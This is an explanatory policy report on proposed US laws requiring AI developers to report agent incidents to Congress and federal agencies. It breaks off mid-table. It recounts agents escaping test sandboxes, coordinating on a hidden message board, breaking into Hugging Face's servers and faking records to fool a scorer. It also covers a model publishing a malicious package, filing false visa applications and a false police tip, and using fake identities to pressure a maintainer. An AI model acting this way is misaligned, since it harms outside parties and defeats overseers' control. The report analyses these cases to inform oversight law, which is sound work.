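# What mandatory reporting of AI agent incidents to Congress would require

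## The 2026 incidents and the demand for a reporting duty

Mandatory incident reporting would require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to tell the United States government when those systems act outside the limits their operators set. Congress had not enacted such a requirement by early December 2026, though members had introduced at least two bills that would create one. The central case in the debate dates from July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own test a week after the attack ended.

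### Agents, developers and test environments

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with software tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. A plain chatbot just answers a question, while an agent with a spreadsheet to complete can open files, write and run code, search the web, and try another route when the first one fails. One model can power thousands of agents at the same time, so the same event can look very different depending on whether one counts models or agents.

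The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer puts it to use, for instance in a customer-service product, and an outside evaluator tests it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer and was also running the test.

A test environment, which engineers usually call a sandbox, is a computer system meant to keep an agent apart from the outside world while the developer trains or evaluates it. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. For some tasks, the company also switches off internet access. The isolation is rarely total, because agents often need to install ordinary software packages. OpenAI let them do so through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

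Developers also remove some protections on purpose. A public product runs behind classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with hacking. With the filters on, a low score in a hacking test could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a filter blocked the request. OpenAI therefore switched the filters off for ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The score then reflects the most the model can do, and the company uses it to decide how strong the safeguards must be before release. The drawback is that the agents most able to break out face the fewest barriers, and containing them depends almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

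### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It starts with training runs in the spring. On 8 May, an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file there in the process. On 12 May, another stuck agent left a note in the same place asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the package service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

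On 26 May, agents got past the controls and reached the internet through the package service. On the same day, in an unrelated research run, other agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to write to that company's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

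A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity crashed the service. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found signs of a full compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter rules. OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

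OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know of the message board or grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders in June. The rebuild wiped the board, but nobody had dealt with the behaviour behind it.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, through a different weakness, and had a new message board the same day. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, which serve its real users. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, taken various internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

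Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, counted more than 17,000 recorded events, and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists that contact under 16 July, working from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference; the later technical report has 17 July.)

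On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity on the company's network, where agents were by then attacking internal systems. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them, which meant the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part publicly on 21 July, 56 days after the first confirmed breach of its internet boundary.

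### What OpenAI disclosed later

The first acknowledgement mentioned a combination of OpenAI models, including a "pre-release model", but did not give the number of agents. A week later, OpenAI described that model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The May breach became public in the Black Hat talk in early August. The 27 June alert appears to have become public only 60 days later, in the technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated it as the report's main news.

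METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's invitation, together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

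METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were after the test's solutions. It concluded that the agents mainly sought to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's own analysis supports this: its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks under discussion on the board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer their task called for but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

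### The Casar letters against the companies' accounts

Many members of Congress know these events through two letters from Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Casar sent the first with 28 colleagues on 10 August and the second alone on 2 September. Most of his dates and numbers agree with what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have published. Some need correcting, and a few of those corrections affect what a reporting law should require.

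The August letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), predates the full accounts and describes a single agent that spent more than four days loose on the internet. METR counted more than one agent. As Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its wording to say that the campaign it could reconstruct lasted about four and a half days from 9 July, of which about two and a half were inside its systems. OpenAI's timeline starts earlier, with agents reaching the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than a day before Hugging Face's first recovered action. "More than four days" therefore fits the campaign but overstates the time spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

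According to the same letter, the agent targeted a second AI company. OpenAI gives a narrower account, in which agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, an AI cloud company, and used it as a base. Modal confirmed that the agents did not breach its own platform or isolation.

In the September letter, Casar (2026) dates the first breach of the internet boundary to 26 May, which matches OpenAI's log. OpenAI is the only source for that date, because METR's remit began on 26 June. Other irregularities came earlier. OpenAI has since dated the earliest stray file in the package service to 20 April, and on 13 May an agent that had permission to use the internet tried a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. A law that covered only escapes from a test environment would miss the 13 May event.

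Casar also says that OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that in each case "evaluations were allowed to continue". This is accurate for 27 June but simplifies the second case, in which OpenAI shut down the compromised service, rebuilt it, and restarted the evaluations two days later. The fixes lasted only about a day, so OpenAI can still be criticized, but for misreading the problem rather than ignoring it.

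The numbers 1,200 and 700 come from METR and cover agents that took part in one message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They don't measure how many agents misbehaved over the whole period from April. Casar also writes that agents faked records and tried to alter logs "to avoid detection". METR did find this, with small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, but it attributes the behavior to agents trying to get past the test's scorer. The letter gives the impression that they were hiding from OpenAI's staff, a more serious charge that METR's explanation does not support.

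### Three meanings of "reporting to Congress"

Lawmakers and commentators use the phrase for three quite different arrangements, and the Hugging Face case shows how much turns on the difference.

A statutory report, which the law obliges a developer to file, would normally go to a government agency, and Congress would learn of it from the agency. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, works this way. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer would have seven days to notify the Secretary of Commerce once it knew or reasonably believed that a reportable incident had happened. The Secretary would then notify specified congressional leaders within 48 hours where the risk was imminent, and within 30 days of any follow-up report. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran presented the bill as an early-warning mechanism. The text of the *AI Incident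 Reporting Act* from Rep. Moran's office (2026) also requires the Secretary to specify which categories of information a developer must report. What Congress received would therefore depend on the Commerce Department's rules and on what the department passed along.

An answer to an inquiry begins with a request from members of Congress. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published (2026). Casar and his colleagues then sent 23 questions and requested the logs, the records of what the agents did. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after their deadline, and Casar found the reply insufficient, mainly because it did not include the logs. Such a letter has no legal force, unlike a subpoena, which is a binding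 order that a committee can issue but an individual member cannot.

Under voluntary public disclosure, companies choose what to publish, and Congress learns of it when the public does. Both congressional letters drew their facts from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's blog posts and from press reports. OpenAI published within a day of making the connection, faster than the seven days in Moran's bill, and no law required it to produce its 37-page technical report. But Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion first and could not name the source. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI alone would have decided when to disclose it. By then, OpenAI had not published the May breach or the June alert, and it is unclear whether either would have become public without the attack.

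Other companies have since voluntarily disclosed incidents. In October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed among other things that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force on AI then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. It adds that three federal agencies later published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. These measures involve only the executive branch, and none requires anyone to inform Congress.

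### The bills in early December 2026

According to GovInfo's record of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, the day before agents seized control of OpenAI's package service and nearly four weeks before the public knew of any OpenAI involvement. The bill had a single sponsor, and LegiScan's July entry for the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records only one step after introduction, a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

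The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's acknowledgement. It has broader support. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and shows the bill with two committees as of September. The bill is also much larger. According to Obernolte's office, its requirements rise with the size of the developer and include independent audits and risk-management frameworks as well as incident reports. A uniform national standard would replace differing state rules, which raises the question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

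Several related proposals take different approaches. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary federal programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced systems. They cited the summer's agent attacks when they pressed for a vote in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have a separate bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch".

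Neither chamber is known to have passed any of these bills. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. President Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among members. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

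Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) forecast investigations in both chambers. The Associated Press, in *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), also expected a Congress ready to challenge the president. For AI companies, the immediate change is in who controls inquiries. From January, Democrats will chair the committees, choose the hearings and control subpoenas, so members in Casar's position will no longer need Republican chairmen to back a request for logs. Lieu has privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

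The outlook for a statute has changed less. Democratic leaders will control the floor schedule, and their party has its own proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. But the lead sponsors of both reporting bills are Republicans, who will soon be in the minority. Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour light-touch bills over the heavier regulation that some incoming members want.

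A reporting duty alone is towards the light end of that range, since it would not stop a developer from training or releasing anything. The White House has already told developers to disclose incidents at once, so the president could veto a bill that wrote the same demand into law, but doing so would be awkward. He would have more to object to in the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and a national standard.

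## What counts as a reportable incident

Federal agencies and members of Congress have proposed three fundamentally different definitions of the events developers should report. Guidance that three agencies published in October describes an agent exceeding limits its operator set. The AI Incident Reporting Act lists things a model may try to do or be able to do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act is mostly about events on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The guidance clearly covers three of the five incidents examined below and arguably the other two, while the FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly cover any of them.

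### The three definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks.) Its central term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Hoefer notes that this is the administration's terminology. The guidance applies the term SI to existing agents, so "SI agent" here means much the same as "AI agent".

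A control incident requires one or more agents to take significant uninstructed actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The actions must also compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that was not a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

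The AI Incident Reporting Act uses the term "reportable activity". Section 2(b)(2) of the text from Rep. Moran's office divides it into seven categories:

- (A) Behaviour expressing that a model is trying to evade human oversight, mislead its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, gain access it has no permission for, or otherwise undermine its operators' control. Some behaviour in evaluations is exempt.
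- (B) Theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work. Attempted theft counts if it had a credible prospect of success, and so does a model's own attempt to move its weights out.
- (C) Capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.
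- (D) Evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that the implications could be serious.
- (E) Capabilities that could give people substantial new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- (F) Near misses, meaning cases where an incident or harm of the kinds above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.
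- (G) Anything else relating to serious harm that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

The FRONTIER Act uses the term "critical safety incident". The July text from Rep. Trahan's office has four triggers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them;
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of the model;
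- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour are exempt.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things: help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

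Both bills would require developers to report when a person steals a copy of a model's weights. The guidance would not treat that as a control incident, because no agent misbehaved. An attempted theft can also be reportable under Moran's bill, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires actual access, modification or removal.

### Control incidents and other failures

An AI agent's break-in to a computer is sometimes a cybersecurity incident. The federal definition of that term covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system, or that violate security rules. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is harmed. The Hugging Face attack was both. An agent that makes a payment without permission, contacts outsiders or moves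 machinery could cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agencies consider an agent that obeys injected instructions to be acting on instructions, so they do not count its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer makes the same distinction for jailbreaks.

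Moran's bill has no equivalent test. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to break into a server is still trying to gain access without permission, so the Commerce Department would receive reports of hijacked agents alongside reports of agents that overstepped on their own. A hijacked agent needs better protection from hostile text, while an agent that oversteps unprompted needs different training or tighter containment. A report should at least state which kind of incident the developer thinks occurred.

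Category (E) would require a report of a dangerous capability even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a laboratory would have to report it if a routine test showed that its new model can design a working pathogen. The guidance and the FRONTIER Act's incident triggers would not require this report, although the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

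An ordinary malfunction is a failure at the task within the limits the operator set, such as a customer-service agent quoting the wrong price. If the same agent issues refunds after its operator told it not to, it has broken a limit, and the action would be significant if the refunds totaled enough money. The two are harder to tell apart when the operator never stated the limit, as in several of this year's cases.

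### Four cases besides Hugging Face

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of overstepping, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The 20 visa applications fall into that category. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

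Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to Philadelphia police after Anthropic told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions, which forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Police told the Associated Press that they found the tip marked as spam and that it never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

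The malicious package did more damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

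Inside the exercise, the model found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a package with that name containing hidden malicious code and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model tried to get money to buy one before it found a provider that did not require it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner. The hidden code sent out credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

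Early in its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working out what to do), the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the system clocks showed the year 2026.

The fifth case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs, which agrees with AISI's count.

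In the worst run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, unlike Anthropic in the package case. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought it necessary.

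### The five cases under each definition

The table applies the three definitions as written. It does not account for whether each model and developer would be large or capable enough for the bills to cover.

| Case | Federal guidance | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Control incident | Yes, under (A), and probably (C) | Disputed: depends on "loss of control" |
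| 20 visa applications | Control incident, if "significant" | Disputed: no break-in and no clear attempt to evade control | No |
| False police tip | Disputed: broke only an unstated limit | Probably not: it misled police, not the operator | No |
| Malicious package | Control incident | Disputed: evaluation exclusion, and the model treated its targets as simulated | Disputed: depends on "loss of control" |
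| AISI test | Control incident | Probably, under (A), and possibly (F) | Disputed: depends on "loss of control" |

The police tip is the hardest case for the guidance. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages, which include filling in forms, so a company could argue that the action was instructed. But nobody told the model to invent a witness statement, and the guidance covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones. Anthropic itself lists the behaviour as submitting a form that the model should not have submitted. It remains unclear whether one tip in a spam folder is "significant", a word the agencies do not define.

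The visa applications show a gap in category (A) of Moran's bill, which covers only a model's attempts to evade oversight, get round a safeguard or undermine control. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. AISI explains its own case similarly, and METR traced the Hugging Face attack to agents trying to pass a test. The category seems to have been written with more rebellious models in mind, whereas these agents overstepped to finish a job. The wording on unauthorised access still applies if the job takes an agent through someone else's server, but it may not if the agent uses a public web form.

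The package case raises a related difficulty, which is whether a model can attempt "unauthorized" access to a system it believes it may attack. In its trace, the model treated the targets as part of the exercise. The workable answer is to judge permission from the owner's side. Anyone can establish that the security company never agreed to the intrusion, but it is much harder to establish what the model believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A reporting duty that depended on the model's beliefs would excuse a developer whenever its model wrongly concluded that it was allowed to attack.

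### The exclusion for behaviour in evaluations

All five incidents took place in tests or automated exercises, so the evaluation exclusion in category (A) could determine how much Moran's bill would achieve. A developer could exclude behaviour only if it was "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour was "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment".

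An exclusion makes sense because developers run tests to see whether a model will lie or resist shutdown under pressure, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to file a federal report every time a model did so. But the wording fits hacking tests badly. A company could argue that a capture-the-flag exercise is designed to elicit break-ins, so a break-in during one is not reportable. The better reading is that the exercise permits break-ins inside the simulated network, so access there is not unauthorised. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic designed a test to elicit attacks on strangers' servers. The word "solely" also weakens the company's argument where a misconfigured network or an impossible task contributed to the result.

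"Production deployment" is less clear, because the bill does not specify whether it refers to the model or to the particular copy under test. If it refers to the copy, the exclusion covers nearly every test, but if it refers to the model, the exclusion does not cover tests of models that customers can already use. The difference would affect a large share of testing, because developers keep testing models after release.

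Under the requirement that the behaviour not indicate similar behaviour in deployment, the company with the most reason to be optimistic has to make the prediction. Anthropic could have made a reasonable case in July that its incidents met this requirement. Its models ran without the safeguards included in public versions, and it believed those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It also considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. AISI likewise saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

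The later evidence weakens that case. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A developer following that advice could seldom say with confidence that an attack during a test has no bearing on deployment. AISI's follow-up (AISI 2026) also considers models outside testing, since companies increasingly give them long tasks without human supervision.

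A developer that concludes the exclusion applies would file nothing, so nobody outside the company would see the decision, and the Commerce Department would have no document to question. A regulation could remove most of the doubt about when the exclusion applies by limiting it to behaviour whose effects stayed inside the test environment. Routine safety tests would then remain exempt, but the exclusion would not cover any of this year's five cases.

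Companies might also overlook the exclusion's limits. It applies only to category (A), so a hacking test that reveals a serious cyber capability can still be reportable under (C). It also covers evaluations, but the trouble at OpenAI began in training runs.

### "Loss of control" and the catastrophic threshold

None of the five cases came close to the 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so none would be reportable as harm from such a risk. This includes the Hugging Face attack, although it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a kind of conduct the definition covers. The published accounts do not report the theft of any frontier model's weights either.

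The deception trigger would cover few additional incidents. It applies to deception of the developer, but the agent in AISI's test misled a software maintainer. METR found agents at OpenAI faking records to get past an automatic scorer. That comes closer to deceiving the developer, because a scorer is part of how a developer checks its models. But the deception would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably deny that cheating on a test does.

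That leaves "loss of control of such model", which the bill doesn't define and which has no threshold of harm. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control when it can no longer stop the model, for instance because a copy is running on someone else's machines. OpenAI could have ended its test at any time, and AISI terminated its runs within an hour of the alert, so neither lost control in this sense. On a broad reading, a developer loses control once its agents are acting outside their limits without its knowledge. OpenAI would then have lost control by 8 July, and AISI sometime between 25 and 28 July.

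The text gives some support to the broad reading. The deception trigger refers to catastrophic risk, which is defined with a high threshold, but the loss of control trigger does not. The definition of catastrophic risk also uses the phrase "evading control" rather than "loss of control", and courts usually presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. A company facing penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation would still argue for the narrow reading, which the everyday sense of "loss" supports.

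A regulator might not be able to settle the argument. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act lists the regulations that the Commerce Department must or may write, on subjects from risk frameworks to auditor licensing, but the definition of a critical safety incident is not among them. Moran's bill, by contrast, lets the Secretary add categories and requires clear descriptions of what developers must report. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would leave company lawyers to interpret its most useful trigger until a court ruled on it.

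### Near misses and luck

People or systems outside the developer limited the damage in all five cases. Hugging Face found the intruders itself. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package. A maintainer rejected the code from AISI's test, though AISI concedes that in several instances harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A website marked the murder tip as spam, and the State Department did not process the visa applications.

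Category (F) of Moran's bill covers harm avoided through this kind of luck, whether because of a third party's conduct, a user's lack of capability or intent, or "other fortuity". The rejected code is the clearest example among the five, because a stranger's good judgement kept the agent's code out of publicly used software. Whether a successful attack would have posed a serious risk to public safety depends on how widely people used the project and what the code did.

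The word "only" narrows the category considerably. Suppose an agent sends a malicious file to a hospital, the recipient deletes it, and the developer's monitoring stops the agent a minute later. The developer could argue that its safeguards helped prevent the harm, and so file nothing under (F). The category also omits cases in which a safeguard held but nearly failed. The guidance includes them because it defines a near miss by the risk, regardless of what averted it. An OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May is plausibly a near miss under the guidance. Under Moran's bill, it could be reportable only under category (A), as an attempt to get round a safeguard.

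An attempt under category (A) is reportable however small the danger, but a near miss under (F) is reportable only if it threatened national security or public safety. In practice, (A) already covers many near misses by agents, and (F) adds most where weapons, cyber capabilities or stolen model weights are involved. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no near-miss trigger. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending incident reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

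### Broad and narrow definitions

The best evidence for a broad definition comes from OpenAI, where an internal team noticed the agents' message board and some of their forbidden internet access around 26 May. Category (A) would have covered the internet access. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the Commerce Department could have had a report in early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report only under the broad reading of "loss of control". A report would have given the facts to someone outside the team that was running the agents, but it would not have guaranteed a better response, since OpenAI had the facts and still misjudged them.

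Minor events can also have the same cause as serious ones. In both the visa case and AISI's test, an agent worked around an obstacle, and Fortune reports that Anthropic is modifying its training in response. If the government received reports of only the serious cases, it would learn late that this behavior is common.

A broad definition could require companies to report trivial incidents. One of the four behaviours Anthropic lists in the same October report is the use of link-shortening services to get round limits in its model's web-fetching tool. Read literally, category (A) covers this, because it is an attempt to circumvent a safeguard and the category has no minimum level of seriousness. The faked records in OpenAI's transcripts would count too, as attempts to deceive evaluators. If each transcript needed its own report, officials would spend their time on trivial reports and might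 overlook a serious one. Companies would also have an incentive to over-report, because they can be penalised for a missing report and filing a useless one takes little effort.

Much of this problem comes from how incidents are counted. Anthropic has already grouped six runs into three incidents according to the organisation affected, and AISI said its 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents. Requiring one report per pattern, with a count of occurrences and the worst example, would sharply reduce the volume without hiding anything. Moran's bill allows this because it tells the Secretary to minimise duplication and "undue reporting burden". However, a sympathetic Secretary could use the same phrase to narrow category (A) until it covered very little.

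Companies can also screen large numbers of transcripts themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An earlier, smaller review had missed the fourth because it didn't include one set of transcripts. Counting every transcript that an automatic filter flags as an incident would be impractical, but the reviewed results are few enough for any agency to read.

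A severity filter depends on who sets it. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the alert of 27 June and advised that the run could continue. Anthropic considered its October cases significantly less severe than its earlier break-ins. That is fair as a comparison of technical harm, but the Philadelphia police called the delay in telling them unacceptable. A narrow definition leaves these judgements entirely to the developer when it knows least about what its agents have done. On the evidence of 2026, missed warnings have done more damage than surplus reports would have, so a broad definition with grouped reports for minor events is the better choice.

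Mandatory reporting would work better with a common severity scale, so that "significant" meant the same thing at every company. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set their own criteria and scores for incidents and near misses. They also list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

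## Who must report, to whom and how soon

Both House bills require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. They differ on which developers must report, how much a developer must know before the deadline starts to run, and what the department then tells Congress. In the Hugging Face case, the filing date varies by up to 23 days depending on when the deadline starts to run, and by six days depending on whether the deadline is 24 hours or seven days. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, congressional leaders would learn of some reports within days but might never learn of others. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get one anonymised summary a year.

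### Which developers the bills cover

The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary of Commerce decide who must report, and nobody has to report until the Secretary designates them. Under the text from Rep. Moran's office, the Secretary has 180 days after enactment to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary must consult developers and outside experts, and must give particular weight to whether a model can do, or is likely to do, the things the bill makes reportable.

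A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a measure of size does, since a model that is good at hacking is a risk however little it cost to train. But the department has to know what a model can do before designating it, and only the developer has that information for an unreleased model. One of the models in the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The bill allows regulations that list models by name, which would have missed the prototype, or regulations that cover every model above a given capability, released or not, which would have included it.

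The FRONTIER Act uses a formula instead. In the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Developers fall into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. The financial tests include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties at this tier |
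|---|---|---|
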